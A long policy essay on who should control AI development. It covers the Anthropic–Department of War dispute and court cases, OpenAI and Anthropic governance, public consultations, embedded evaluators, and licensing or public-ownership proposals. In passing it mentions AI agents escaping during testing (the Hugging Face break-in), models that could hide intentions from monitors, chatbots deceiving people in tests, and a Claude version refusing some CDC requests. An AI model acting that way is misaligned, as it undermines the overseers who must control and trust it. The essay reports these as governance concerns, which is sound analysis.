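
Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to mass domestic surveillance and to fully autonomous weapons. As Amodei explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An agency could have Claude combine millions of those records to work out which church each person attends and which protests they have joined. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He objected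 to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help the Department make them more reliable.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

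Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter of 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Department. On the morning it arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close".

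### What other developers accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply models to the Department. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that OpenAI struck a new deal after the Department broke with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

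Amodei was criticising a competitor, but the underlying question is fair. A company that accepts all lawful uses can say it opposes mass surveillance. But if its contract only repeats existing law, the government may still buy location records and have a model analyse them.

### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts.

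| Date in 2026 | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Suspends the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

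The Department damaged its own case with a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers argued that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the government praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

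She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. By the summer the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It still worried that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a future version.

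That worry has some basis, since training determines what a model refuses to do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Lin saw no sign of malice in that incident, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The Department also tests each new model before using it.

The appeals court considered a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental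 black box" at the May hearing. She and Judge Gregory Katsas later held that the Department of War had "ample support" for seeing a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Rao's point applies to every frontier model, so it does not explain why the Department excluded only Anthropic. The majority's decision depends on letting the Secretary judge which suppliers to trust, which is reasonable when he is choosing software for his own department. But Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

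The appeals court had apparently not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Lin's decision struck down the much wider ban on government and contractor business with Anthropic, though the government was expected to appeal, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026).

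### The government, the supplier or Congress?

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute gives a more careful version. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they cannot remove Amodei. Commanders also need to know that a tool will remain available.

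Anthropic's supporters reply that declining a sale is ordinary business. Amodei accepted that the Department could choose another contractor and offered to help it switch. The government went further and told other companies not to deal with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation told the appeals court that the government's action threatened free speech and the free market, according to BCLP, the law firm that wrote its brief. Other contractors might now hesitate to warn the public that a product is unsafe for a use the government wants.

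A third position is that Congress should write the limits, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei decides how much surveillance Americans must accept. Amodei's complaint that the law is outdated supports this position. A contract with one developer protects Americans only until the government buys from another, as it did here.

These positions conflict less than the two sides' language suggested. Congress can set the rules, the Department can choose its suppliers within them, and a developer can decline to supply it. The two sides mainly disagree about what should happen before Congress acts. Hegseth's approach lets the military do anything that no law forbids. Under Anthropic's approach, the military could still do the same things, but with another developer's model.

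### Control by law and control by order

An executive order and a statute give the public different amounts of influence, although officials often describe executive control as democratic because voters elect the president.

| | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The president or a cabinet member | Majorities in both chambers, normally with the president's signature |
| How quickly? | Three days from Hegseth's ultimatum to the ban | Usually months or years |
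| Can elected opponents take part? | Only if the executive consults them | Yes, through debates, amendments and votes |
| How can it change? | The president issues another order | Congress passes another law |

Speed matters more in a war, when Congress cannot approve each operation, than in setting a standing rule on whether the military may analyse Americans' personal records. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Department directive, which the executive can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives the executive more freedom than it may seem to, because government lawyers make the first judgement about what is lawful, sometimes in secret.

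The two kinds of control also overlap, because Congress often delegates decisions to officials. It gave the Secretary both powers he used against Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which supports Anthropic, agrees that Congress gave the Department substantial power over supply-chain risks. The courts therefore had to decide whether Hegseth had stayed within what Congress allowed. In the California case, Lin found that nothing in the statute authorised him to make every defence contractor stop working with the company.

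The executive can also control a developer by bargaining with it. In June, Anthropic and the administration reached an agreement that let the company release two models, Fable and Mythos, after a shutdown over security concerns, according to TechSpot. The public has little say in the terms of such an agreement, even if it is sensible.

### Refusing to sell and vetoing a policy

A company's refusal to supply its product is a veto only if the government then cannot carry out its policy at all. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, but he had also told the company that the Department had many other suppliers.

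Michael alleged one arrangement that would be closer to a veto. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If so, that was a poor proposal, because a commander should not have to call a company during an attack. A fixed prohibition is easier to plan around, since the Department knows in advance that it needs another tool.

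The same distinction applies to the government. It can refuse to buy Claude because it dislikes Anthropic's terms, and Lin said it was free to choose its suppliers. But barring a shipbuilder from using Claude in its civilian business is a punishment, because that use has nothing to do with what the military buys.

### A majority's will and its limits

If most voters supported Hegseth, he would have a stronger claim to choose the military's software, but he still would not be allowed to punish a critic. The First Amendment protects critics even from popular elected officials. This protection serves democracy because voters cannot judge how the military uses AI if the people who understand the technology are afraid to discuss it.

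Unelected judges can overrule a president without undermining democracy when they are enforcing the Constitution and laws that Congress has passed. The judges here decided whether officials had obeyed those laws, and did not choose the military's policy. A brief for 149 former judges argues that national security is no exception to ordinary judicial review, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed it. Courts still have good reason to give military judgements some weight, since a judge knows less than a general about what a weapon needs to do.

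### Changing the facts

Suppose Congress, after public hearings, passes a law expressly allowing the Navy to use AI that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval, and Anthropic still refuses to supply Claude for this. Anthropic can no longer complain that the law has not caught up with AI, and its refusal now goes against a decision by elected legislators. But it may still decline, because the law lets the Navy use such a system without requiring anyone to build it. If Congress also required developers to supply the Navy, Anthropic would have to comply or persuade a court that the requirement was unconstitutional. A law authorising mass surveillance would raise a further problem, because the Fourth Amendment limits searches even when Congress approves them.

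If only Anthropic's model were good enough for the missile system, and its nearest competitor were two years behind, Anthropic could block the system for two years by refusing to sell. The government would then have a much better case for compelling supply, but no better case for calling Anthropic a saboteur. It should compel supply only under a law that provides for payment and appeals. Anthropic could still be right that its model was too unreliable, and forcing it to sell would not fix that.

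### Should people hand decisions to AI?

The Pentagon dispute was about which people should control AI, but in November 2026 AI leaders argued over whether people should ever hand control to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give such systems decision-making power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI.

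Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Altman argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. As competitors, they had a commercial reason to contrast themselves with the company. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

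Amodei's distinction works for the car but not for the autonomous weapon that his company refused to power, because the weapon decides who dies by completing its task. It may be more useful to ask whether voters could take the power back. A legislature could let an AI system decide welfare claims this year and withdraw that permission next year if the system treated people badly. Withdrawing it would be much harder if the welfare agency had by then dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

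## Can a company's own governance stand in for public control?

A company's own governance cannot stand in for public control over decisions that could badly hurt outsiders. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed at least two models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body with a public mission the power to choose company directors. But those bodies choose their own members. Developers have also consulted the public and let in outside evaluators, while keeping the final decision on nearly everything.

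### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later raised money through a for-profit business that the non-profit controlled. It then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could intervene because states supervise charities. OpenAI changed its plan after the attorneys general pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025).

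In October 2025 the two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Its control comes from a special class of shares and not from the size of that stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main powers:

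- Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, in most cases, create new shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

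The foundation's board picks its own members, and neither attorney general can appoint or dismiss any of them. But under an agreement with California that neither side can end alone, OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its own power to appoint directors. The Attorney General can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

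Californians and Delawareans elect their attorneys general, so they have some indirect influence over OpenAI. People elsewhere have no such influence, although OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

The main weakness is that the two boards overlap. Everyone on the foundation's board also sits on the company's, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The foundation's directors are therefore mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI promised that a second director would serve only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, but it had not named one by September 2026. By then it had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

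The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since offered some evidence, testifying at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its questions had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted.

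His testimony shows that the committee can use its power when a model comes up for release. The Hugging Face break-in happened earlier, during testing, and it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' previous escapes. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", which determines what the committee can veto.

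### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it was never a charity, so no attorney general has a similar agreement with it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing for its stock-market listing, divides control among five classes of shares:

| Share | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
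| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Class A | Public investors and co-founders, among others | The remaining 49.9% |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| Class N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

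If the co-founders agree, they win any general vote even when every other shareholder opposes them. If most of them cannot agree, their special share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

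Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and its trustees choose their own successors. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees hold no equity in the company. That makes them more independent than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who also sit on the board they supervise.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise the company and replace directors, but they do not decide whether to release a model. The trust's original design also entitled it to advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

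The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the co-founders can elect the other three. But for one of the trust's four seats, the "designated" seat, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate, or its removal of a director without cause, and put the decision to a vote of employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes this arrangement. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

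Suppose the trust wants a board that will delay a profitable but risky model, and the co-founders disagree. The trust can count on three directors and the co-founders on three others, so the designated director has the deciding vote. If the committee rejects the trust's candidate, Anthropic's employees decide who gets the seat. They may care a lot about safety, but many of them also own shares that a delay could make less valuable.

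### Can others overrule the trust?

The special share held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no expiry date, but under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

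Outsiders could not settle the question because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong, the charter in force before the listing did not let stockholders convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. Any way to override the trustees therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

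After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's co-founders and employees together can overrule its trust. If so, the trust protects the company's mission much better from outside investors than from the people who run the company. He expects the trust to become the dominant power once enough co-founders have left.

The public cannot enforce the mission. The trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for an aim rather than for particular people, so a member of the public cannot sue as a beneficiary. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its interests. If the company is listed, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

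Even a clear legal power to replace a company's leaders can fail in practice if employees oppose its use. After OpenAI's non-profit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he soon returned. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they tried to replace its leaders, because a developer is worth little without its researchers.

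### What happened when companies asked the public?

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. The winners tried methods such as video discussions and crowdsourced audits of models. They found that people's views often changed, that polarised groups struggled to agree, and that it was hard to recruit people with poor internet access.

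OpenAI then set up a team to work on public input. In 2025 the team asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge possible chatbot answers, and compared their judgements with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on other people's. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

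About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one experimental model on each. The two models did about equally well in tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in nine social categories, including age and disability. This is modest evidence that public input need not make a model less capable. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

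In October 2023, Meta held a community forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities accepted chatbots that used past conversations or behaved like humans, as long as users knew. Meta said the findings would inform its work on AI but did not promise to follow them.

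A much larger consultation gave people no more power. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work. Their answers may help Anthropic design a better product, but the company heard only from people who already used Claude.

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues present the Democracy Levels framework, which can be used to compare these exercises. It rates how much decision power an organisation hands over, on a scale from zero to five. At level zero, the organisation decides alone. At level one, a democratic process informs its decision. At higher levels, the process has more power over the decision itself, and at the top level it also controls which questions it takes up. The framework assesses the quality of a process separately, so a well-run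 discussion can still have little power.

| Exercise | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants and later survey | One | OpenAI chose which findings to adopt |
| Collective Constitutional AI, experimental model | Above one | Public votes largely determined the principles, though researchers screened and combined them |
| Collective Constitutional AI, Claude 3 | One | Anthropic chose which principle to use |
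| Meta's community forum | One | Meta promised only to consider the results |

A low level of public influence is acceptable for deciding how human a chatbot should seem. But none of these exercises asked whether a company should train or release a model that might kill strangers, which is the decision the public has the best claim to make. A citizens' assembly with public authority could consider that question without waiting for a developer to ask it.

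### Do outside evaluators make the companies accountable?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

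An evaluator who is already inside the company has better access than METR had for its restricted investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and can notice a problem before it causes an incident. Published findings could also help California's Attorney General enforce SB 53.

METR's staff at Anthropic have less power than bank examiners. Examiners work for a public authority, enter under a law that the bank cannot cancel, and can report to officials with the power to order changes. METR's staff are there by agreement and cannot stop a release. If they found that a model can hide its intentions from its monitors, they could warn the public, but Anthropic would decide whether to release the model. Anthropic's redactions could also remove a technical detail that other experts need to check the warning. Some redactions are justified for security reasons, but they would be less of an obstacle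 to checking the warning if a regulator could read the complete report.

### Can a company make AI governance democratic?

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal distinguish "agents of democracy" from "democratic agents". An agent of democracy strengthens values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion. A democratic agent makes decisions on behalf of people who have authorised it to do so, either directly in an election or indirectly through a body they elected.

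A company can be an agent of democracy if its commitments are more than public relations. But Erman and Furendal argue that good behaviour alone cannot make it a democratic agent, because nobody has authorised it to decide for the public. On this view, Anthropic's trust would lack democratic authority even if the company appointed very wise trustees and published everything they said.

Two elected attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, which OpenAI might cite as public approval of its structure. That is more public approval than Anthropic's structure has, but agreeing not to object is much less than authorising a company to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

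Erman and Furendal's argument is about who has the right to decide, so it does not show that company measures are useless. Companies can also act faster than legislatures. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the "critical" level for hacking ability. Neither California nor the AI Office had announced an order for such a pause by early December 2026. Even people who want strict laws have reason to prefer a company with a working safety committee to one without.

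The defence is weaker when a company uses its own measures as a reason to avoid legal ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain found it narrower than the older Preparedness Framework, which calls for stopping development once a model reaches critical capability in biology, hacking or AI research, and commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators. The newer framework lacks the first promise and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. If only the newer framework counts under SB 53, the stronger promises will be the hardest for California to enforce.

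Legislatures can turn company measures that work into law, as California did with safety frameworks. Erman and Furendal give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private organisation that monitors compliance with the laws of war because governments gave it that task in the Geneva Conventions. A legislature could similarly give independent evaluators a right to enter AI companies without the invitation they now need, and a duty to report to a public regulator.

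## Which public institutions could control AI development?

A licensing regulator would most directly address decisions that could seriously harm outsiders, because it could stop a company before it trained a dangerous model. Publicly built AI would give people an alternative to corporate products but would not restrain the companies. Public ownership would concentrate a lot of power in one government or laboratory. A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, but another body would have to enforce its decision.

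### A regulator that can refuse permission

To set up a licensing system, a legislature decides which models need a licence and which nobody may build. A developer then submits a plan before training, lets inspectors in while the model trains, and hands over the finished model for testing. It can release the model only if the regulator approves, and the regulator can withdraw approval later.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a system of this kind in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would run the system, with advice from a board of experts. The main rules come from Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed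 by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

| Type of AI | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at most mental tasks or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Ban it permanently |
| AI with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons | Ban it |
| AI trained with at least 10^25 operations | Pause development until the department has staff and rules, then require a charter, a plan before development and approval before release |

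Developers would have to give the department full access to their data centres and other facilities, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department could also change the definition of advanced AI as the technology improved. The penalties would be far harsher than those in SB 53. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individuals could be barred from working in the industry for ten. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, also includes the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

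In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, and accuse them of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises. Casar adds that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". He ignores SB 53 and the AI Act, but food trucks, unlike frontier models, do usually need a permit before they open.

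### Would the bill ban today's models?

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would make existing AI systems illegal. The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any of six precursor traits. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

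The criticism of the wording is largely fair. A developer that merely kept such a model on its servers could be breaking the law, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Deceiving people is another listed trait, and many chatbots have done it in tests. The sponsors may not mind, since they want to pause frontier development. But they describe the pause as temporary, and if the ban on these traits outlasted it, a developer with a charter still couldn't use a model that automates research. Their early summary suggests a milder approach, in which the department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities. Congress could make that the first step and limit prosecution to developers that refused.

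In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether that would include a coding agent that improves training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He doubts that a ban would mean much without a definition officials can enforce. He finds it more practical to require developers to test a model before using it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria. A licensing regulator could set them, and could more easily check whether a developer has used an untested model than whether the model "could lead to" superintelligence.

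The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific progress. The pause would cover the largest general models, which scientists use, though not some medical tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took far less than 10^25 operations to train. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even for years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He was responding to an early version of the bill that covered AI matching human performance, whereas the bill as introduced covers AI that exceeds it.

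Several employees of leading developers, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, disagree with him and endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

### Lessons from embryos and aircraft

Britain has licensed research on human embryos since 1991. Parliament set the limits, including a ban on keeping an embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and anyone who breaks it can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority decides each licence application within those limits. Doctors and embryo researchers cannot chair it and must be a minority of its other members.

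Science has still advanced under this system. Researchers developed a technique that uses a third person's DNA to prevent some inherited diseases. Parliament voted to allow it in 2015, and the authority licensed the first clinic in 2017. That would be a long wait in AI development, however. Embryo research also has a time limit that is easy to check, while nobody has an equally simple test of whether an AI model is too dangerous to train.

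The main weakness of licensing is that the regulator may depend on the industry for its knowledge, as aviation shows. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate to the industry, because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them.

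Defenders can reply that the agency eventually grounded the plane in the United States for 20 months, which it could do only because airlines needed its permission to fly. They can also propose reducing the dependence by paying regulators well, limiting moves between the regulator and the industry, and copying the embryo authority's majority of outsiders.

The bill's choice of a cabinet department is harder to defend. A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, and Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic showed how a secretary might use power over a developer to settle a dispute. A board whose members serve fixed terms would be safer if the courts let Congress protect them from dismissal.

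### Publicly built AI

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes a "public option" that would compete with companies' models, as a public health insurance plan competes with private ones. Congress would fund the models, and a transparent public agency would train them. Officials would decide, with public input, whether to train on copyrighted works and who gets access when computing power runs short. Anyone could build on the models, and companies would have to match the public models' price, quality and ethical standards to keep customers.

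In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland released Apertus, an AI model they had built, along with its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. The team honoured websites' opt-outs from AI crawling, even for pages archived before the owner opted out. Apertus is evidence that a developer can honour opt-outs and still produce a working model.

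Apertus is weaker evidence that a public body can compete at the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is too few to trigger the pause in Sanders's bill.

California's SB 53 also provided for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would let researchers train or study models without renting capacity from a large company. The law asked a group of academics, workers' representatives and others to plan it by January 2027, but only if a later state budget funded the planning.

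Public projects are small next to Meta's capital spending, which was about $72 billion in 2025:

| Public project | Budget | Time Meta took to spend as much in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus | About 100 million Swiss francs | 15 hours |
| National AI Research Resource, as a US task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | 13 days |
| The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion, partly private | About four months |
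| CalCompute | Nothing in SB 53 itself | Not applicable |

The comparison is rough, because Meta also buys computers for its social networks and Alps serves many other scientists. But it suggests that a public option would usually be well behind the best corporate models.

A more serious weakness of public AI is that it neither prevents a company from training a model that might escape its control nor gives the company a reason to wait. Schneier proposes public AI as a counterbalance to corporate AI, alongside stronger democratic institutions to govern both. Public AI could also help those institutions find good inspectors. Someone who has trained a large model would make a better inspector than someone who has only read about it, and a public laboratory would let people gain that experience without working for a company such as OpenAI.

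### Public ownership and a "CERN for AI"

A government could instead own the developers, in whole or in part. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a public fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Reason (2026) puts the rate at 50% and objects that the tax would also apply to companies such as Nvidia and Dell, which existed long before OpenAI.

Shares would bring the fund money but not necessarily control. If it acquired half of Anthropic's Class A shares, for example, it would have about 25% of the general vote, and the co-founders could still outvote it with their special share.

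Nationalisation would go further. Congress would authorise the government to take over a developer, and officials would appoint new managers who could halt a project without going to court. The Constitution would require fair payment to the developer's shareholders. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley, would only have the government study the idea. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to Congress Docket. The programme would also propose options for oversight, including nationalisation.

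The United States did something similar in 1946, when Congress put nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that owned the country's bomb-making material and factories. From 1954 the commission also had to promote private nuclear power while regulating its safety. Critics complained that these two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and split the jobs between two agencies. A government that owned a frontier AI developer would have a similar conflict, since a safety order would delay its own project.

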